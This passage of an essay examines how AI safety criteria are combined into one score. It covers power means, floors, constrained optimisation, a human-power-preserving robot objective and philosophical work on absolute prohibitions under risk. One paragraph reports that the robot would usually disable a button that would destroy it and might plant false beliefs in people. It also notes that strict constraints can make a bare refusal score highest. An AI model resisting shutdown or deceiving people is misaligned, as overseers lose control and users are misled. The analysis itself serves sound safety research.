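Training on the minimum can also alternate between criteria. Suppose privacy scores 0.60 and honesty 0.61, and each training step raises the lower score by 0.05 but reduces the other by 0.04. After the first step, privacy is at 0.65 and honesty at 0.57. The next step raises honesty to 0.62 and reduces privacy to 0.61. Over four steps, the minimum goes from 0.60 to 0.57, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.62.

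A milder exponent avoids most of this switching. At p = −1, the rewards for improving privacy and honesty differ by only about 3% at the start, so a training step would give them almost equal weight. At p = −100, one reward is more than five times the other, and the switching largely returns.

The experimental evidence for such instability is indirect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained models to give correct answers in fewer words. A multiplicative reward matched ordinary training on task performance and shortened the answers. Rewards that added a brevity bonus only when the task reward was above a fixed threshold did worse and produced overly short answers, which the paper attributes to unstable optimisation. A fixed threshold differs from a changing worst criterion, but both make the reward's slope jump.

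In the medical experiment, appropriateness varied between runs by ±3.6 points with verbatim all-or-nothing groups, ±2.2 with the weighted sum and ±1.9 with a single all-or-nothing group. If vetoes caused the variation, appropriateness should have varied most with the single group. Three runs are too few to establish whether they did.

### Limiting trade-offs between people

Aggregation also matters when an AI system's actions affect several people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an objective for a robot that tries to preserve people's ability to pursue their own goals. They measure a person's power by the effective number of goals the person can reach. Someone who can reach X goals with certainty has log₂ X bits of power, so a choice between two options is worth one bit.

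The robot combines people's power at a given moment by adding up X^(−ξ) over everyone, and it tries to keep the sum small. The parameter ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. For a fixed number of people, this ranks situations exactly as a power mean of the X's with exponent −ξ does. The paper uses ξ = 1, so its ranking matches that of the harmonic mean.

Suppose a robot tries to minimize the sum of 1 divided by each person's number of options. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one person with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options the other person gains, and the loss is never worthwhile. The robot can still trade smaller losses when both people have many options. It can then offset taking one option from the first person by giving two to the second.

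Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this form from a list of axioms and state how far the protection extends. Let k other people have two options each. Before the loss, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards it is above 1, whatever the others gain. The loss can therefore never be offset if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, this protects a person's last choice against the gains of one other person but not of two. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Reducing one person to a single option and giving the other two five options each lowers the sum to 1.4, so the robot would count this as an improvement. Protecting one person against the combined gains of a million others requires ξ of about 20. A fixed exponent protects each person less as the group grows, just as it protects each criterion less when a safety score includes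 more of them.

The 2025 paper tests its objective in a grid world where a locked door blocks a person's path. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The simulation had only one person, so it did not test trade-offs between people. The 2026 paper works out the robot's behaviour in simple models and leaves empirical tests to later work.

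Both papers also report incentives that a designer might not want. The robot would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would otherwise permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. Concave aggregation limits how far one person's gains can offset another's loss, but it does not prevent errors in the measure of power.

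### Smooth rewards, floors and constraints

Designers can keep some of a strict rule's effect while still rewarding small improvements during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a graded correctness score F, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the other rewards by F/(1 + e^(−F)). This factor is 0 when F is 0, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for its other qualities, but the formula also rewards F directly, so even a small gain in correctness is rewarded.

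Some smooth approximations are unsafe to use. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that almost any rule for combining objectives has a smooth version, and approximates the maximum by an average that gives each value x the weight e^(αx). Reversing the sign of α gives a soft minimum. With weights e^(−5x), A's total is 0.088. If its four good scores rise from 0.95 to 1.00, the total falls to 0.082, because the good scores lose weight. Training on this rule could therefore make A less honest, which a power mean would never reward.

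A strict score can also keep a system from finding good behaviour. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) studied training that focuses on an agent's worst episodes and often ignores strategies with high returns. They proved that, under certain conditions, such training gets stuck at a local optimum. Their remedy is to sample difficult situations while still learning from successful strategies. Their result concerns episodes rather than criteria, but a developer could apply the same idea by starting with an exponent near 1 and lowering it during training.

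A floor gives a similar benefit with less effort. In the example with two zeros, repairing the first zero raises the geometric mean from 0.15 to 0.34 if the floor is 0.01. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items, trains with a weighted geometric mean and a floor for this reason. But it first rescales each objective so that the best list in a group scores about 1 and the worst gets the floor. If a safety evaluator did this, the least bad of several unacceptable answers would score about 1. Yu and colleagues avoid this by capping the rescaled scores at 0.5 when no response in the group exceeds a set threshold.

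The developer can then remove the floor for the final evaluation, so that a true zero still makes the total zero. This catches a system that still fails a criterion completely after training, but it doesn't train the system to avoid that failure. Under a geometric mean with twenty criteria, the gap between the training total and the evaluation total can be large, as the earlier figures for a score of 0.01 show. A negative exponent narrows the gap. The evaluation should also include criteria that weren't used in training, since such criteria revealed the fall in appropriateness in the medical experiment.

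Constrained optimisation separates the goal from the limits. Yuan and colleagues point to Safe RLHF, a method that treats harm as a cost with a limit on it. In general, such a method maximises

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. If the limit is 1%, measured harm is 3% and the step size is 10, λ rises by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 at each update. It falls again once harm is below the limit. At any one moment this is a weighted sum, so reducing harm still earns something while other limits remain unmet, and there is no flat region.

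A 1% limit on average harm could still let through one catastrophic answer in a hundred. The limits may also conflict. Heitzig and Potham noted that using human power as a constraint might leave the problem with no solution. If there is no solution, λ keeps rising until helpfulness hardly affects the reward, and a bare refusal may again score highest.

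## Whether any single moral failure should decide

An evaluator who lets one zero bring the total to zero is making the moral claim that nothing done well elsewhere can make up for certain failures. Philosophers call such views *absolutist* and debated them long before anyone scored AI systems. Most of the debate concerns what people may do to one another, but much of it also applies to safety scores.

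### Side constraints and lexical priority

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a well-known modern defence of absolute limits, treats rights as *side constraints*. These limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimising rights violations. They forbid framing one innocent man even if that would stop others from framing five. Nozick's reason is that each person has only one life, so if one man suffers for the benefit of others, their gain does not compensate him.

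Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, counts Nozick as an absolutist, though he notes that Nozick nearly retracts this view in a footnote. Huemer also cites Kant, who held that one must keep every promise whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit.

These views share a structure that Huemer, using John Rawls's term, calls *lexical priority*. One consideration has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can outweigh it. The idea extends beyond rights. Derek Parfit, for example, suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. The usual example compares one person's death with other people's mild headaches, and many philosophers hold that preventing any number of headaches would not justify the death.

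*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes several ways to justify such a priority. The higher consideration might outweigh any number of lesser ones, or give the agent a reason to leave them out of the decision. It might also cancel their value, so that if an official disregards someone's life to give passengers a more exciting ride, the passengers' pleasure counts for nothing.

Annihilation resembles cancellation because once system A's harm score is 0, its four scores of 0.95 add nothing to the total. Lee-Stronach asks whether value can also be partly cancelled. A power mean with an exponent of 0 or below gives one model of partial cancellation. At p = −1, raising A's honesty score by 0.01 adds 0.0014 to the total if its harm score is 0.50, 0.0001 if it is 0.05, and nothing if it is 0.

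There is also a practical argument for absolute limits. If an agent weighs every violation against its benefits, a single overestimate of those benefits can lead it to commit a terrible act. An absolute limit prevents that mistake, although the agent can still misjudge whether an act is of the forbidden kind.

### Criteria, chances and people

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of one option, uncertainty aggregation combines its possible outcomes, and social aggregation combines the preferences or judgements of different people.

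In Baum and Slavkovik's example, a moderation system must decide whether to censor the Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl after a napalm attack. The photograph's historical importance counts against censoring it, while the girl's dignity and the distress it may cause viewers count in favour. If the designer let users vote instead, each voter would still have to weigh these features, and the designer would have to decide who may vote and how to count the votes. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is harder to see.

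A safety score for a single answer mainly combines different values, so arguments about weighing one person's interests against another's need not apply to it. Nozick argues that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. That argument doesn't apply when a user willingly gives up some privacy for better help, because the gain and the loss fall on the same person, but it does apply if the system leaks a stranger's medical records to help the user.

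Under Rawls's *maximin* rule, which also concerns people, the best social arrangement is the one in which the worst-off group does best, although Rawls puts equal basic liberties first. He asks readers to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. He thought that, with so much at stake and no basis for estimating probabilities, they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other.

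The economist John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but rejected maximin. He thought that people in this position should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads to the highest average utility. He pointed out that someone who used maximin to make risky choices would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. When applied to people, maximin lets a tiny loss to the worst-off outweigh enormous gains to everyone else.

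Suppose one policy gives the worst-off of five people a welfare of 0.300 and the other four 0.50, while another gives the worst-off person 0.299 and the others 0.90. Maximin ranks the first policy higher. Under a power mean with equal weights and p = −1, the first policy scores 0.44 and the second 0.64. The second still scores higher at lower exponents, until the exponent drops below about −9.4. Harsanyi's objection is therefore decisive against the minimum but much weaker against moderately negative exponents.

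Rawls replied that he meant maximin for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients. His argument therefore gives little support to scoring an AI system's individual answers by their worst criterion.

### A zero point that gives each person a veto

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, has argued for combining people's utilities with a weighted geometric mean instead of a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide 100 dollars, and each values every dollar equally. A weighted sum gives all the money to whoever has the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, every division ties. Now let Alice's weight be ψ and her share a. The geometric mean is

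a^ψ × (100 − a)^(1−ψ)

Its logarithm is highest where ψ/a = (1 − ψ)/(100 − a), which gives a = 100ψ. With equal weights, each person gets 50 dollars.

This calculation assigns each person a utility of zero for receiving nothing. In bargaining theory, zero is usually what a person would have without an agreement. An agreement that leaves someone no better off than that has a geometric mean of 0, so it ranks below any agreement that benefits everyone. Agreements that would leave someone below zero are ruled out in advance. Each person with a positive weight therefore has a veto, but someone with a weight of 0 does not, because 0^0 counts as 1.

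Changing where zero is set changes the result even if nobody uses the veto. If Alice would have 40 dollars without an agreement, the formula multiplies her gain, a − 40, by Bob's gain, 100 − a. With equal weights, she gets 70 dollars.

The choice of zero can also determine who pays whom. Suppose Alice's factory earns 60 by polluting, and the pollution costs Bob 100. If she may pollute without his consent, the equal-weight solution has Bob pay her 80 to stop, which leaves each of them 20 better off than under pollution. If she needs his consent, she would have to pay him at least 100 to earn 60, so she doesn't pollute and nobody pays. The air is clean in both cases, but Alice receives 80 only in the first.

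The weights leave just as much open. Suppose the feasible outcomes form a convex set. Take any outcome u that gives everyone positive utility and that no alternative improves for one person without making another worse off. Some weights φ₁, …, φₙ make u the best outcome under a weighted sum. The geometric mean then also ranks u highest if person i's weight is

ψᵢ = φᵢuᵢ / (φ₁u₁ + … + φₙuₙ)

This works because, among outcomes with the same weighted sum, the geometric mean is highest where ψᵢ/uᵢ is proportional to φᵢ. In the money example the φ's are equal, so a 70/30 split corresponds to weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula can therefore justify almost any efficient bargain, and someone has to defend the zero points and weights on moral grounds.

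Giving each person a veto is easy to defend because each person can refuse to take part. That reason doesn't apply to a criterion such as privacy, so an evaluator who lets a privacy failure bring the total to zero needs another one, such as the rights of the people whose data is at risk.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked how an absolute prohibition should apply when nobody knows whether an act falls under it. In their main case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The absolutist they have in mind forbids killing him if he is causing the avalanche by accident, but nobody can tell whether he is.

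Huemer extended the problem to every view with lexical priority. If an absolutist forbids any act that might be of a forbidden kind, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid almost everything, because almost any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten. If the absolutist forbids only acts that are certain to be of that kind, the prohibition would almost never apply. The remaining possibility is a threshold, such as a risk of 1%, above which no benefit can justify the act.

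An evaluator has to make the same choice when converting a risk q of serious harm into a harm score.

| View | Harm score | Score at a risk of 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| No risk allowed | 0 if q is above 0, otherwise 1 | 0 |
| Only certain harm forbidden | 1 − q | 0.994 |
| Threshold of 1% | 1 − q/1%, but never below 0 | 0.40 |

The threshold gives the most sensible scores, but it leads to a paradox. Suppose a system receives two unrelated requests, and answering either carries an independent 0.6% risk of serious harm. An answer scores 0.40 on harm and 0.95 on four other equally weighted criteria, while declining scores 0.70 on all five. At p = −1, answering totals 0.75, so it is better to answer each request, whatever the system does about the other. But the risk that at least one of the two answers causes harm is

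1 − 0.994² = 1.2%

Together, the two answers exceed the threshold, so if the evaluator scores them as one act, the total is 0. Giving both is then forbidden, even though each is permissible on its own. Huemer thinks any acceptable theory should avoid this result, on the principle that two rights don't make a wrong.

Stricter limits on each act only postpone the problem. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller than the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, that chance is 0.001%. After 1,006 such convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person has been punished exceeds 1%, and after a million it exceeds 99.99%. An absolutist who applied the threshold to all the convictions together would have to close the courts.

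Another option is to let each decision depend on the risks already taken. Huemer objects that the standard of proof would then depend on who sat on the jury. Jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in their next case, while a new jury needed only 95%.

### Replies to the threshold problem

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* by basing the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. If the two requests put different people at risk, each person faces a risk of 0.6%, which is below the threshold. Nobody faces the combined 1.2%, so nobody is entitled to object to it, and the system may answer both.

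This works only if the risks fall on different people. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs a separate, potentially harmful drug for each of three conditions. If each drug carries a risk of 0.6%, she faces 1.8% in total. Whether the treatment is permissible then depends on whether the doctor's decision counts as one act or three. The same difficulty arises when a user asks a chatbot for medical advice many times.

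Huemer raises a more serious problem for such views with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways. The threshold is a 10% risk to any one person.

| Tactic | Innocent people at risk | Greatest risk to any one of them | Expected deaths of innocents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 1 | 10.1% | 0.1 | forbidden |
| Bomb a building | 500 | 10% | 50 | may be permitted |
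| Destroy one of ten cities at random | 10 million | 10% | 1 million | may be permitted |

A rule based only on each individual's risk can rate the certain deaths of a million people as better than a one-in-ten chance of killing one person. An evaluator who used it would need at least to add a limit on total expected harm.

Patrick Hawley proposed a two-step rule that removes every option whose risk exceeds a threshold, then chooses among the rest. Lee-Stronach tests it on thirty patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding well to drug A and a 10% chance of responding well to drug B. The wrong drug harms the patient. Even with a threshold as high as 95%, the rule removes the option of giving everyone drug A, because the chance that nobody is harmed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which leaves a 96% risk of harming someone. The rule also removes the riskier option of giving everyone drug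 B, and a separate prohibition on needlessly risky drugs rules out giving some patients A and others B. No option is left, although drug A is clearly the best choice for each patient.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, reply that ordinary expected utility theory can represent an absolute priority by putting an upper limit on the total value of the lesser good. In the version in Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, and the value of curing headaches rises with the number cured but never reaches 10. A donor chooses between a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life, which has an expected value of 0.1 units, and one that is certain to cure enough headaches to be worth about 5 units. The headache charity has the higher expected value, even though no number of cured headaches could outweigh a life that was certain to be saved.

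The upper limit determines how much risk the donor may accept. If a life is worth V and headaches can never be worth more than L in total, a chance of saving a life above L/V outweighs any number of headaches. Below L/V, enough headaches can outweigh it. In the thesis, both numbers are 10, so headaches worth 5 units would outweigh a 40% chance of saving a life. Setting L at a hundredth of V would lower the threshold to 1%. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the theory explains why a small risk matters less than a large one.

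The most obvious drawback of this approach, as Martin Smith points out, is that equal harms no longer count equally. In his example, the first person's headache has a disvalue of 1, the second ½ and the third ¼, so the total never reaches 2. The tenth person's headache would count 1/512 as much as the first. Adding acts together also remains a problem. If the donor receives the same sum again and the headaches already cured count, further cures are worth only about 0.001 units, and the life-saving charity is the better choice. If earlier cures don't count, curing headaches is better again.

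In *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), Smith instead explores ignoring risks below a small threshold. Suppose one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. With a threshold of one in five million, the agent may hand a pill to a friend. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk rises to one in a million, above the threshold. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent may ignore all ten.

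Smith's solution is to decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how probable it is. Splitting a risk into narrower categories can also make it look acceptable in a safety score. A system that leaks ten kinds of personal data, each in a separate 0.3% of answers, would score 0.70 on each of ten criteria with limits of 1%. On a single privacy criterion with the same limit, its leak rate would be 3% and its score 0.

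Huemer would give up absolute priority and assign each violation a large but finite weight, multiplied by its probability. If a serious harm has a weight of 1,000, a 0.6% risk of it has a weight of 6. Two answers with benefits of 7 each are then permissible both separately and together, since their total benefit of 14 exceeds their total weight of 12. This removes the paradox, but because the method is again a weighted sum, large enough benefits can outweigh even a harm that is certain to occur.

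### When every option scores zero

Suppose a caller tells a company's chatbot that a customer has collapsed at home and asks for his address so she can send an ambulance. The chatbot has three possible responses.

| Response | Privacy | Honesty | Avoidance of harm | Total at p ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the address | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Refuse and explain why | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsely claim to have no record | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

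All three totals are 0, so the rule gives no guidance. The false claim ties with the refusal even though it does worse on honesty and no better on any other criterion.

Giving a forbidden outcome infinite disvalue has the same effect. Smith describes a doctor choosing among three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient. The risk of death is 20% for the first drug, 1% for the second, and a tiny fraction of 1% for the third. If death has infinite disvalue, any chance of it makes the expected loss infinite, so all three drugs come out equally bad and the theory permits any of them. Smith proposes measuring deaths and lesser harms on separate scales and comparing expected deaths first, which selects the safest drug.

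A power mean needs a similar tie-break. One method is to replace every zero with the same tiny number ε. If the failed criteria have a combined weight of W, the geometric mean becomes ε^W times a factor that depends on the other scores. As ε shrinks towards zero, the option with the smallest W wins, and the other scores matter only in a tie. The same holds for negative exponents. With equal weights, the option with the fewest zeros wins. The false claim has two zeros and comes last. The refusal and giving the address tie, and the refusal wins by 0.95 to 0.90 on the remaining criterion where they differ.

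*Leximin*, a refinement of maximin that Amartya Sen proposed, compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest, and so on. Here it gives the same ranking for the same reason. Under both methods, a difference of 0.05 therefore leaves a collapsed man without help. Both treat a complete failure on privacy as equal to a complete failure on harm. If harm has a weight of 0.50 and the other criteria 0.25 each, giving the address has a W of 0.25 and refusing has 0.50, so the vanishing-floor method ranks giving the address first. Ordinary leximin does not use weights, so it still ranks refusing first.

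*Threshold deontology* uses information that the scores leave out. On this view, a prohibition holds until respecting it would do enough harm. The chatbot may reveal the address to save the man's life but not to deliver a parcel. This fits many people's judgements, but someone has to decide how much harm is enough. Lee-Stronach reports that Jackson and Smith later argued that uncertainty is a problem for this view too.

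Baum and Slavkovik treat handling such dilemmas as part of a system's moral competence. The system may choose the least objectionable option, ask for outside help, or put off acting. If the chatbot could itself call an ambulance to the address, it might avoid all three failures. When every total is zero, the most useful response may be to look for another option or pass the case to a person.

### Which violations deserve a zero

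In a power mean with annihilation, a zero on any criterion makes the total zero, but above zero, a high score on one criterion can partly make up for a low score on another. Suppose a system tells a lie to keep a birthday party secret and scores 0.95 on four other equally weighted criteria. Someone who agrees with Kant that all lying is forbidden would score its honesty at 0, making the total 0. Someone who thinks the lie is a minor fault might score it at 0.60, which gives a total of 0.85 at p = −1 and 0.79 at p = −4. Changing the exponent makes far less difference than changing the honesty score, so most of the moral judgement is in deciding which violations score exactly zero.

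The boundary between violations that bring the total to zero and those that don't is hard to draw, because violations differ by degree. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson raises a related difficulty, arguing that theories that rank outcomes by lexical priority permit circular choices, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. A score that one failure can bring to zero avoids circular choices, but a very small difference in conduct at the boundary can decide whether good scores elsewhere count.

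Differences in severity make it even harder to decide which harms should score 0. If causing one death scores 0, then causing a million deaths also scores 0, and both systems get the same total. If the score reaches 0 only at a million deaths, a single death scores 0.999999 on a linear scale and about 0.95 on a simple logarithmic one, and a system could pass with either score. An evaluator who wants one death to fail a system and a million deaths to count as far worse has to score one death as 0 and compare the failed systems by another measure, such as expected deaths.
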